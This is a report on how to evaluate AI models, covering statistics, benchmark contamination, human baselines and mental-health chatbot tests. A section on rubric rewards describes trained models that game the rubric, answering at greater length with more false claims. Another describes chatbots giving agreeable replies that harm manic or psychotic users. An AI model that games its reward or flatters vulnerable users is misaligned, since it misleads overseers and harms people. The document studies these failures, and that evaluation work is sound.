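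Adding test items doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of grader. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analysed a safety test in which three models graded 141 responses. Differences between the graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In two applications, standard errors that ignored such choices were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been.

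### Whether one model is better than another

If the team treats the scores of A and B as independent, the interval for their difference is ±0.034, and A's lead of 0.02 could easily be chance. But both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A *paired* comparison averages the difference on each question, which cancels out the shared difficulty. The interval becomes ±1.96 × 0.30 × √(2(1 − r)) / √n, where r is the correlation between the models' item scores. With r = 0.7, it is ±0.019, slightly less than A's lead.

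Two models can therefore differ significantly even though their separate intervals overlap. In APEX-Accounting, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 52.6%, and its interval of 49.0% to 56.3% overlaps Fable 5's, but the paired difference of 3.8 points was still significant. However, a correlation of 0.7 may be too high, since the intervals that Benchek and colleagues published for two pairs of neighbouring models imply roughly 0.45 to 0.5. At 0.45, the interval for the difference between A and B would be ±0.025, and the team should call them tied.

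Repeated runs help more in a paired comparison than with a single score, because pairing removes the variation caused by question difficulty but not the randomness of the answers. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

A leaderboard also involves many comparisons. Nine models make 36 pairs, and testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about two false differences even if all nine models were equally good. Benchek and colleagues used the *Benjamini–Hochberg* correction. Each test gives a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the two models were equally good. The correction sorts the 36 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/36, the next with 2 × 0.05/36, and so on. It accepts every difference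 up to the last one that falls below its limit, which keeps the expected share of false findings to about 5%. Thirty-four of the 36 differences passed. The 1.2-point difference between Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not, so their order in the table is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

### Choosing the number of items

A team should first decide on the smallest gap between models that would change someone's decision. It then needs about this many items:

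n = 2(1 − r) × (2.8 × standard deviation / gap)²

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. With a standard deviation of 0.30, the formula gives:

| Smallest gap that matters | Items if r = 0.7 | Items if r = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 40 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 170 | 310 |
| 0.03 | 470 | 860 |
| 0.02 | 1,060 | 1,940 |

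Halving the gap to be detected quadruples the number of items needed. At r = 0.7, a benchmark of 600 items would detect a true gap of 0.02 only about half the time, even though the interval is ±0.019. Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new benchmark, based on a gap of three points and scores that vary somewhat more. Few teams can pay experts to write 1,000 case files, so many professional benchmarks can only distinguish models whose scores are far apart. A pilot with 50 items and two models gives rough values for the standard deviation and r. If the items come in groups, the team needs more items.

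### Fixing and disclosing the conditions

A difference can be statistically solid and still come from the test conditions. Benchek and colleagues gave five models spending limits of $1 to $50 per task. These are the results for two of them:

| Model | Score with a $1 limit | Score with a $50 limit | Average spent under the $50 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 11.8% | 55.2% | $32.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 47.2% | about 52% | $5.25 |

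An accounting firm that can spend up to $1 per task should choose Muse Spark. If the limit were $50, Fable 5 would score about three points higher at six times the cost. A leaderboard that reported results at only one of these limits would mislead some readers.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists other conditions to record, including the exact model version, the prompt, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. It also wants evaluators to name the provider, since the same model can have different capabilities when different companies run it. A team that improves its prompt by trial and error should do so on items that don't count towards the final score, and give each model the same amount of tuning.

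Access to tools in a test should match the claim the test is meant to support. *APEX-Agents* switches off web search so that others can reproduce its results, but a law firm whose staff search the web every day may want a test with search on.

Benchmarks also need a rule for scoring refusals and failed runs. If a model refuses 10 of 100 questions and averages 0.80 on the rest, it scores 0.72 when refusals count as zero and 0.80 when the team leaves them out. The 0.72 is usually the better headline score because a refusal leaves the client without help, but the team should also report the number of refusals. Technical faults should be treated differently. Benchek and colleagues excluded runs that failed because of the provider's systems, but gave zero to runs in which the model submitted nothing or used up its budget.

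Such rules can change while the benchmark keeps its name. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* now covers 100 tasks and averages four runs, compared with 160 tasks and three runs in the July paper. It also reruns a task up to three times after a persistent system error or model failure. The top score has risen from 56.4% to 71.5%, but some of that rise may come from the new rules rather than better models.

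*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of the cases.

### What a fair human baseline needs

A human baseline depends on the test conditions as much as a model's score does. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed reports on 101 benchmarks that involve images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the team recruited them, what resources they had and how their test differed from the model's.

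Participants should belong to the group named in the claim. If the claim is that a model matches a tax adviser, the baseline should come from many practising advisers who haven't seen the items or the rubric. If advisers' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the profession's mean can be estimated only to within 0.25 with three advisers, but to within 0.04 with 30. Having 30 advisers do ten items each is therefore better than having three do 100 each.

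Advisers being compared with a model should have the files, software and reference books they use at work, and as much time as a client would pay for. The team running the comparison should record how long they take. If the team bans AI tools, it should say so, and it may want a third group of advisers who use the model, because a firm is often deciding between an adviser alone and an adviser with the model's help.

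An hourly rate with a bonus for accuracy is a sensible compromise for paying the advisers, because a flat fee per item rewards rushing and an hourly rate alone rewards working slowly. The advisers and the model should get the same instructions about how complete an answer has to be. Otherwise the advisers may lose points for brevity, as the physicians in ClinConsensus may have done.

Blind grading also has to hide which responses came from people, so the team should put all responses in the same format and correct typing errors. The team should compare the average professional attempt with the average model run. Taking the best of eight model runs would be unfair unless the professionals also got eight tries.

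### Twelve accountants and Claude Opus 5

Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports a study that Mercor published in October. Mercor hired 12 accountants to do simplified versions of four APEX-Accounting tasks. Each task required finding the right numbers in a company's files, doing the calculations and delivering a table. Barton calls the accountants junior, but all were licensed and they averaged about five and a half years' experience.

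They scored about 37% on average. Single attempts ranged from 0% to about 90%, and most took between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, taking less than ten minutes each time.

The gap is too wide to be explained by chance, even with a sample of only 12 accountants. If their individual averages had a standard deviation of as much as 20 points, the uncertainty on the 37% would still be only about ±13 points. The small number of tasks is a bigger problem. A model that fails on half of all such tasks would have a one in 16 chance of being able to do all of four tasks drawn at random, and repeating those four wouldn't show whether it could do others. The simplification also matters, because no model on Mercor's current leaderboard scores above 71.5% on the full benchmark.

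The choice of tasks also made low human scores likely. Their authors had originally designed them to make models fail, with hidden requirements that build on one another, so overlooking one number could ruin a whole answer. The authors expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%. Unlike in a real job, the accountants had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement.

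Experts did far better on APEX-Accounting when Benchek and colleagues checked the benchmark. Independent experts solved 20 of the full tasks with only the prompt and the files, and their answers conflicted with the reference answers on 3 of 276 criteria. These experts may have had more experience or more time, and the comparison may have been more lenient, but the difference suggests that the 37% is partly a result of the test conditions.

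Barton puts the cost per criterion met at $10.35 for the accountants, based on the US median wage, and $0.21 for Opus 5, a ratio of 49. That ratio partly reflects the accountants' lower accuracy, and per criterion attempted it is about 18. Neither ratio includes the cost of paying someone to check the model's work.

Mercor also sells ready-made tasks from the network of experts that built its benchmarks, and a result in which models outperform accountants is good publicity for training on such tasks. If Opus 5's developer had bought similar ones, the model would also have been trained on tasks like those in the test, while the accountants had no such practice. Barton acknowledges many of the study's limits and writes that the results don't make accountants replaceable. A repeat of the study by an accounting firm, with tasks drawn at random from its own work, would still be more convincing.

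The study supports the narrow claim that, on a few well-defined tasks that depend on careful reading of files, Opus 5 was faster and more accurate than licensed accountants working alone. The claim in the post's title, that AI "Now Outperforms Junior Accountants", is much broader than the study supports.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose tax advisers read all the answers from models A and B and count the serious errors, meaning those that would cost a client a large sum:

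| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Mean of the 30 lowest item scores | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Serious errors in 600 answers | 12 (2.0%) | 2 (0.3%) |
| 95% interval for the error rate | 1.0% to 3.5% | 0.04% to 1.2% |

A's better average may well be real, but most firms should choose B, because over 10,000 clients A would make about 200 serious errors and B about 33. The intervals are wide because serious errors are rare, so a team that cares about these errors needs more test items where they can occur. The Network likewise recommends worst-case statistics when a test is meant to assess risk.

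An average over criteria can also hide how rarely a model completes a whole task. Fable 5 met 56.4% of the criteria in APEX-Accounting, but a single attempt met every criterion on only 9.5% of tasks. Over eight attempts, it fully solved 20.1% of the tasks at least once and 1.9% every time. A firm could approach the 20.1% only by paying an accountant to examine all eight attempts and pick a correct one.

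The team should count serious errors in the professionals' answers as well. A firm can't judge whether a 2% rate of serious errors is too high for a tax model without knowing how often its own advisers make equally serious mistakes.

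## Keeping a benchmark sound after release

A benchmark begins to lose value once its builders release it. Models may train on the items, developers may tune their models to the rubric, the leading models may reach the highest score the test allows, and the rules of the field may change. Each problem shows in a different way:

| Problem | Sign |
|---|---|
| Items in training data | Models know details that an item's text doesn't give, or do worse on new items of the same kind |
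| Tuning to the rubric | Rubric scores rise, but experts who read the responses without the rubric prefer the older model |
| Ceiling | The top models' scores are too close to tell apart, and new models hardly raise them |
| Changed rules | Newer models agree on an answer that the answer key marks wrong |

Dated reference answers take care of most changes in the rules. The other three problems are harder to detect.

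### How items reach training data

Companies train models on text from across the web, so a model may learn a published item from the benchmark itself, from another dataset that reuses it, or from text written by a model that has already seen it. This can inflate scores. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) reports that some models' accuracy fell by up to 13% on a private set of problems similar to those in *GSM8K*, a set of school mathematics problems.

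Usually only a model's developer can search its training data for passages from the benchmark, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in what the model writes. A search also misses paraphrased test items, which can still raise scores. *CoreEval* (2025) cites work in which a fairly small model trained on reworded test items performed about as well as GPT-4.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a search on 500 programming tasks taken from public software projects. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting with a specific name that the task never mentioned, and GPT-5.2 recalled the name from the software's release notes in its reasoning. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. Each of the three could reproduce the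 original solution or exact details of the task's wording for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and might have given hints, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

The same kind of clue can work for professional benchmarks. If a typo had changed the Arvenian reference answer from 5,000 crowns to 5,317, a model that gave "5,317" would almost certainly have been exposed to the answer key.

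### Testing for memory of medical exams

Because the four medical benchmarks they used are public, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested whether memorization explains the high scores. They showed twelve models only the answer options from 2,576 questions and asked them to reconstruct each question. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each reconstruction tested the same thing as the original. The models' success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 26.8% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. On average, models chose the right option for 88.4% of the questions they could reconstruct and 81.0% of the others.

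That looks like memory, but a reader who knows medicine can often guess a question from its options. Three further checks favour this explanation:

- Claude Opus 5.5 read 120 successful reconstructions in two separate runs. Both runs rated 107 of them as inferable from the options and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail of the original. This is weak evidence, because the instructions had told models not to invent patient details.
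- The models received the first half of 180 questions and had to complete them. Naming the benchmark made no difference to how closely they matched the original wording (22.4 against 22.3 on a 100-point scale). Only 14 of 4,320 completions were nearly word for word.
- When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were not reliably more likely to answer it correctly. The gap between 88.4% and 81.0% therefore probably arises because some questions are easier both to guess and to answer.

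So there is no sign that the models remember these questions verbatim. A model could still have learned an answer from a paraphrase or an online discussion, and these checks would not detect that. If the problem were limited to questions a model could reconstruct, the effect on scores would be small. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 89.6% on all 2,576 questions and 88.0% on those it couldn't reconstruct.

### Open and protected materials

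Publishing a benchmark in full lets outsiders find faults and reproduce the results. Ye and colleagues could audit MedCalc-Bench only because they had its notes, answers and derivations. Keeping items secret makes it harder to train on them or tune to them, but readers then have to trust the owner to use sound items and treat every model the same way. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) adds that a popular public benchmark gives developers a reason to keep adjusting prompts and settings, which can change which model appears to win.

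*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes several levels of access:

| Access | What outsiders can check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers public | Everything | Models can train on everything |
| Questions public, answers withheld | The questions | Others can work out the answers |
| Private, with access for researchers | Everything, once they have access | A recipient may leak the items |
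| Fully private | Only what the owner publishes | Readers must trust the owner |

MedMCQA, one of the four medical benchmarks, has an official test whose answers are not public, and developers must submit their results to have a model scored. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore used 1,000 questions from another part of the benchmark, where the answers are public.

Many owners combine a public set with a held-out set. Vals AI tests models on private data but publishes an open sample for most of its own benchmarks, so readers can see what the items are like. In 2025 it reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite matched the larger Flash on several public benchmarks but trailed it by about 10% on private ones covering case law and tax. The public scores may have been inflated, or the private tests may have required different skills.

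A team can avoid this ambiguity by writing one pool of items and dividing it at random. Suppose the Arvenian firm has 600 tax questions, publishes 300 and keeps the rest private. A year later, a new model scores 0.70 on the public half and 0.62 on the private half. With a standard deviation of 0.30 per item, the 95% interval for the difference is 0.08 ± 0.05, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If a model from before the release scores the same on both halves, a difference in difficulty doesn't explain it either.

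Held-out items can leak during testing, because a company that runs a model on its own servers receives every question sent to it. The benchmark's owner should get a written promise that the company won't store the items or train on them, and should never send the rubric. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* mentions having a trusted third party run the tests, but argues for releasing items in a form that models can answer without being able to learn from them. *LLM Olympiad* proposes a sealed exam. Publishing such an exam after every model has taken it lets outsiders look for faults, though the next exam will need new items.

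### New cases every week

A benchmark can also keep adding items that are newer than the models' training data. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects cases every week from four online medical communities in English and Chinese. Each case comes from a discussion with at least one reply by a verified physician. Language models extract the patient's details, the question and the advice. They then check the advice against guidelines and research, and drop the case if the evidence contradicts any of it. Another model turns the advice into grading criteria. The first release had 2,756 cases and 16,702 criteria. Two physicians reviewed 292 of the criteria, and one approved 96% of them and the other 91%.

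Yan and colleagues tested 38 models, and the best, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%. They also scored each model on only the cases published after its training data ended, or after its release if the training cutoff was unknown. On these cases, 32 of the models did worse than on the full set, and Kimi K2 had the largest drop, 3.99 points. The full set includes the newer cases, so the gap between old and new cases is somewhat larger than the drop from the full set. If a fifth of the cases were new to Kimi K2, for example, its gap would be about five points.

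Yan and colleagues see contamination in these drops, but outdated knowledge could have the same effect, and the newer cases may just be harder. The count of 32 out of 38 is less impressive than it looks, because many of the models faced the same new cases, and one hard batch would lower all their scores together. To learn more, the researchers gave six models access to medical literature on cases from January 2026. These are the scores of three of them, in percent:

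| Model | Full set | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

All six improved, which is consistent with a lack of recent knowledge. But the literature might have helped just as much on the older cases, and the experiment didn't test this. A useful control would be an old model whose training ended before the first case. It can't have seen any of the cases, so if its score also falls on the newer ones, contamination isn't the reason.

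*LiveMedBench* takes its cases from public websites, so despite its "contamination-free" label, they can enter the next models' training data. A fair comparison of two models should therefore use only cases newer than both. Automation also has a drawback, because LiveMedBench's rubrics missed most of the clinical errors that Farrow and colleagues added to good answers. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) chose a slower process with more expert involvement for *LiveClin*, which they update twice a year from peer-reviewed case reports with the help of 239 physicians.

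### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubric scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This method is simplest in mathematics, where a program can check the result. Chen and colleagues describe how rubrics extend it to questions without a checkable answer.

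Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small open model on about 20,000 medical questions with model-written rubrics. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the rubrics. Its HealthBench score was up to 31% higher than that of a copy trained on overall marks from 1 to 10 that GPT-4o-mini gave without a rubric.

Researchers trained three copies of a model on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others. The copy rewarded using physicians' rubrics scored 34.8%. The two rewarded using overall marks scored 31.7% when the grader could see a reference answer and 23.9% when it couldn't. None of the copies trained on test items, but all three trained on the same kind of conversation as the test, and one also trained on the benchmark's physicians' rubrics. Their scores aren't comparable with those of a model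 without such training, so developers should disclose it beside the score.

A model can also learn to score higher on a rubric without giving better answers. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 12,519 medical questions and examined two possible causes of this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

One problem is a grader that gives credit too easily. Mahmoud and colleagues had three stronger models check the criteria that, according to the training grader, the model had newly learned to satisfy. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Across the medical and science experiments, 36% of the false credits were for compound criteria that the answer met only in part, which is another reason to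 keep criteria atomic.

The other cause is the rubric itself, and a better grader doesn't remove it. After training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Without the rubric, their ratings on a seven-point scale changed as follows:

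| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false. HealthBench's rubrics also favor inclusion, though less heavily, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

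The judges were all language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar trade-off in medical consultations, using two model sizes and repeated runs. Rubric coverage rose by five points, while the appropriateness of the answers fell by 28. Rewarding precision as well as coverage can help. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), a medical model trained this way won 68.0% of comparisons judged without a rubric, up from 10.6% when only coverage was rewarded.

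A benchmark's owner can't stop developers from training on a public rubric but can check for the effect. Whenever a new model takes first place, experts who can't see the rubric or the models' names should compare a sample of its responses with the previous leader's. If they prefer the previous leader's responses, the rubric probably needs more criteria that penalise errors.

### When the leading models reach the ceiling

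*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* measures saturation by dividing the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. Of 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the paper counts as high.

This count depends heavily on how the paper calculates the standard error. It treats a test with n questions as if it had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's results for MedQA, the first and fifth models are 2.7 points apart. Treating the 1,273 questions as 36 gives a standard error of 5.9 points and an index of 0.81. Using all 1,273 gives a standard error of 1.0 and an index near zero, although the top four models would still be too close to separate. When the paper counted every question,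 only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five, though their order changed little. A team with scores for each item should use paired comparisons instead.

The paper found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private. Larger tests and those put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

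The highest achievable score may also be well below 100%. OpenAI had engineers audit 138 of the 500 programming tasks, chosen because its model o3 didn't solve them consistently. About 82 had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that hadn't been trained on the solutions would therefore probably reach only about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

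If a benchmark's items are sound and cover the whole construct, saturation can be good news because it means the models have mastered the task. The benchmark can still serve as a minimum requirement.

### A maintenance routine

The Arvenian firm could look after its benchmark like this:

1. **Appoint an owner.** One named person answers for the benchmark and has a yearly budget for experts' time. The owner should preferably not work for a company whose models are on the leaderboard. As OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* explains, the company measures its own progress with HealthBench, which it also built. Buyers may want someone else to run the test as well.
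2. **Protect the files.** The firm puts a password on downloads and a *canary string*, a unique run of characters, in every file. Developers can then find the files and remove them from training data, if they choose to.
3. **Number the versions.** A corrected reference answer turns version 1.0 into 1.1, and new or reworded items turn it into 2.0. Vals AI already labels its tests this way, as in TaxEval v2. The firm also dates any change in how it runs the test, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page does for a major upgrade of February 2026.
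4. **Take error reports.** Anyone can report a faulty public item. Two advisers review each report, and the firm publishes their decision. Outsiders can't report faults in held-out items, so the firm pays an independent adviser to check a sample each year.
5. **Set review dates.** If Arvenian tax law changes every January, the advisers review the affected items in December. They also replace a fifth of the items each year and report scores on the new ones separately. Nananukul and Kejriwal recommend a similar cycle for medical tests, with separate scores for questions released after a model's training data ended.
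6. **Rescore old models.** After each correction, the firm regrades the saved responses or runs the models again, depending on what changed. A model that is no longer available keeps its old score in the old version's table.
7. **Decide in advance when to retire the benchmark.** The firm might do so if the top five models are statistically tied within two points of the estimated ceiling, if models score five points lower on new items than on old ones of equal difficulty, or if it can no longer pay for reviews.

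When the firm retires the benchmark, it should mark the leaderboard as closed and give the reason. It can then publish the held-out items and saved responses so that others can check the old results.

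## Testing mental health support

A man tells a chatbot that he has slept badly since he lost his job. Over the next few messages he adds that he no longer answers his brother's calls, that he has given away his fishing gear, and that everyone would manage fine without him. No single remark is an emergency, but together they should lead the chatbot to ask whether he is thinking about suicide. If it only answers each message kindly and suggests a regular bedtime, every reply may look good by itself, and a test that grades one reply at a time will miss that the chatbot never asked.

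OpenAI estimates that roughly 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent while using ChatGPT (cited in Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*). These conversations are private, so few researchers can study them. Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, found only three public datasets based on real counselling, and ChatGPT had rephrased the sessions in one of them. Many benchmarks therefore use *simulated patients*, language models that play a person in distress.

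### Four abilities to score separately

The man's conversation calls for four different abilities, and a warm tone can hide a failure in any of them.

| Ability | What a good chatbot does here | A failure that sounds kind |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising risk | Notices that the remarks together suggest suicide | Treats the problem as insomnia |
| Exploring risk | Asks directly about suicidal thoughts, a plan, and what has kept him safe so far | Says how hard this must be and moves on |
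| Acting on risk | Gives a crisis line for his country and encourages him to ring his brother now | Offers a list of relaxation tips |
| General conduct | Listens, doesn't lecture, and is honest about being a machine | Tells him he can always talk to the chatbot instead of other people |

How much each ability matters depends on the service. If a helpline uses a chatbot only to decide which callers need a counsellor immediately, recognition and exploration matter most. An app that runs without staff needs all four. Neither service can judge from a single total score whether a model is suitable.

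### K-Bench

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) tested 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns with 200 simulated patients. Varying the models' instructions and reasoning settings produced 125 configurations. The benchmark covers suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse.

The researchers built the patients' profiles from accounts by people who had lived through these problems. They then varied 122 features, such as past trauma, sources of support and how openly the person talks, to produce a pool of 14,400 profiles. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays each patient, under instructions that control what it reveals and when. Of the 200 patients, 40 are at no risk. Among the other 160, 89 are in imminent danger and 121 have more than one kind of risk. K-Bench is therefore a demanding test, but its patients are far from typical of the people who talk to chatbots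 about their feelings.

A panel of ten, including clinicians and people who have been patients, wrote the rubric. It has 47 components in seven dimensions. Graders answer 20 of them separately for each kind of risk and the other 27 once per conversation. Six clinicians then rated 151 transcripts, with at least three rating each one. Their combined verdicts were the standard for the automatic grader, which is also GPT-4o.

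| Part of the rubric | Two clinicians agreed | Grader matched the consensus | Mean score of the 125 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of suicide risk | 65.7% | 77.5% | not scored |
| Severity, all four risks | 75.3% | 82.5% | not scored |
| Clinical judgement (recognising risk) | 98.2% | 100.0% | 99.8 |
| Risk exploration | 82.1% | 87.0% | 79.9 |
| The other five dimensions | 92.3% | 99.0% | 98.3 to 99.8 |

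Severity has four levels: none, low, high and imminent. Most disagreements were between neighbouring levels, especially high and imminent. Those disagreements matter because the boundary between high and imminent is where a clinician might call for emergency help. A benchmark can partly avoid the problem by grading what the chatbot does, since two clinicians who disagree about whether the man's risk is high or imminent may still agree that the chatbot should have asked whether he has a plan.

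Exploration was the only dimension that clearly separated the models, with scores from 22 to 93. The overall score shows little of this variation. If the seven dimensions count equally, as the published averages suggest, a model with 60 for exploration and 100 for everything else would get 94 overall. All but two of the 125 configurations scored above 93 overall. In one pair of configurations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher overall than Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite (97.6 to 96.8) but lower on the combined-risk score (87.4 to 92.9), which covers only judgement and exploration. GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest combined-risk score, at 96.1.

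Telling a model to behave like a supportive listener didn't reliably help. Vowels and colleagues compared 61 pairs of configurations that differed only in their instructions. The therapeutic instructions raised the combined-risk score in 24 pairs and lowered it in 37, though the weakest model gained 17.9 points. These instructions told models to listen reflectively and let the user lead the conversation, but did not authorise them to screen for risk unprompted, which may have discouraged some models from asking about risk. Higher reasoning settings lowered the score by 0.6 points on average. A service should therefore test the exact configuration it plans to use.

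### How far to trust K-Bench

Vowels and colleagues write that their simulated patients give a realistic basis for comparing models. To check this, they split the patients' words into chunks of about 20 words and measured how close these were in meaning to chunks from 50 real conversations with a chatbot called Amanda. But the Amanda studies had excluded people at risk, so the researchers could only compare no-risk patients. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that GPT-4o talks like a suicidal person or a frightened partner. Short chunks also can't show whether people reveal danger in the order or at the pace that GPT-4o's instructions prescribe. For example, someone who is ashamed may deny a plan three times before admitting to it.

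The paper's conclusion that its grader, GPT-4o, is more consistent than the clinicians is also weaker than it looks. GPT-4o matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. As with other consensus labels, this comparison favours the grader. If all verdicts were yes or no and mistakes were independent, a grader exactly as accurate as one of these clinicians would match a majority of three about 94% of the time. So GPT-4o seems to be about as good as one clinician, which is still useful. The 94.2% covers all 151 transcripts, including those the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions. The figure for only the transcripts they had set aside would be better evidence.

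The rubric may also fail to penalize a chatbot for not asking about a risk, which is the failure the benchmark most needs to catch. When the grader rates a risk as "none", the other 19 questions about that risk no longer count. Suppose the chatbot never asks the man about suicide, so he says only that everyone would manage without him. If the grader then rates his suicide risk as "none", the chatbot loses no points for failing to ask. This could be one reason recognition scores are so close to 100. The same rule keeps the 40 no-risk patients out of the combined-risk score, so a chatbot that asks everyone about suicide loses no points in that score.

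K-Bench is least informative about how chatbots act on risk. When a patient had several problems, some conversations reached 20 turns before the chatbot got to safety planning or a referral. The rubric then marks those items as not applicable. This scoring is fair, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot would have given the patient a number to call.

The company Kivira Health and a British research network funded the study. Kivira's chief technology officer co-led it and is married to the other lead researcher. The paper discloses all this, and none of it shows that the results are biased. But outsiders can't check for bias because the simulated patients' instructions, the transcripts and the grading code are private to keep developers from training on them. OpenAI's models hold the first six places, and an OpenAI model plays the patients and grades the replies. Regrading a sample with another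 company's model would show whether the choice of grader affects the scores. An independent clinician with access to the private files could check for other bias.

### VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL

Two other benchmarks also use simulated patients. VERA-MH covers only suicide risk, and SIM-VAIL tests for harm that builds up when a chatbot is too agreeable.

| | K-Bench | VERA-MH | SIM-VAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
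| Simulated users | Reveal risk gradually | Reveal risk more or less openly, depending on the profile | Try to provoke a harmful reply |
| Length | Up to 20 turns | Up to 20 turns | Up to 10, ending early if the chatbot fails |
| Scoring | Average over the rubric | Worst behaviour sets each of five ratings | 13 risk scales from 1 to 10 |
| Models tested | 33 | 3 | 9 |
| Test materials | Private | Public | Public |

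The five ratings in VERA-MH are similar to the four abilities above. They cover detecting risk, confirming it with a direct question, guiding the person to human care, holding a supportive conversation, and respecting the limits of an AI system. Each can be "best practice", "suboptimal" or "high potential for harm". A chatbot that gives 19 considerate replies and then shames the user in one gets the worst rating for supportive conversation, even though that reply would barely change an average score. A chatbot that sees suicide risk where there is none gets "suboptimal" for detection.

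To validate the rubric, Bentley and colleagues generated 90 conversations from ten patient profiles. Six clinicians from Spring Health, the mental health company that developed VERA-MH, rated them, three per conversation. All three agreed on 75% of the ratings. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the grader and their consensus, but a consensus is again easier to match than individual ratings. The clinicians had mixed opinions on how realistic the patients were and whether they showed the intended level of risk. In one conversation, the model playing the patient refused the role. A team using simulated patients should therefore have clinicians read the transcripts and confirm that each patient showed the risk in the profile before concluding that a chatbot missed it.

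SIM-VAIL covers harm that a crisis test would not detect. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) combined five vulnerabilities, such as depression and mania, with six things a user might want, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine chatbots, for 810 conversations. They looked for replies that would help most people but make a user with that vulnerability worse. For example, enthusiasm for a bold business idea is usually welcome, but it can push someone who is manic and has hardly slept towards spending all their savings.

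Scores for concerning behaviour were highest with simulated users with psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. Simulated healthy adults who wanted the same six things received safer replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 1.02 on a scale where 1 means no concern, and Grok 4 did worst. Because one Claude model played the users and another graded the replies, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet's score rose to 1.9, which was still better than the runner-up's 3.02 in the original test.

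The rise over time is less clear evidence against the chatbots than it seems, because the simulated user adapts as it tries to cause a failure, and its later messages may be harder to answer well. Replaying a late message at the start of a new conversation would show how much of the rise comes from the message itself and how much from the earlier conversation's influence on the chatbot. Because the simulated users are adversarial, the scores also don't measure how often ordinary users get such replies.

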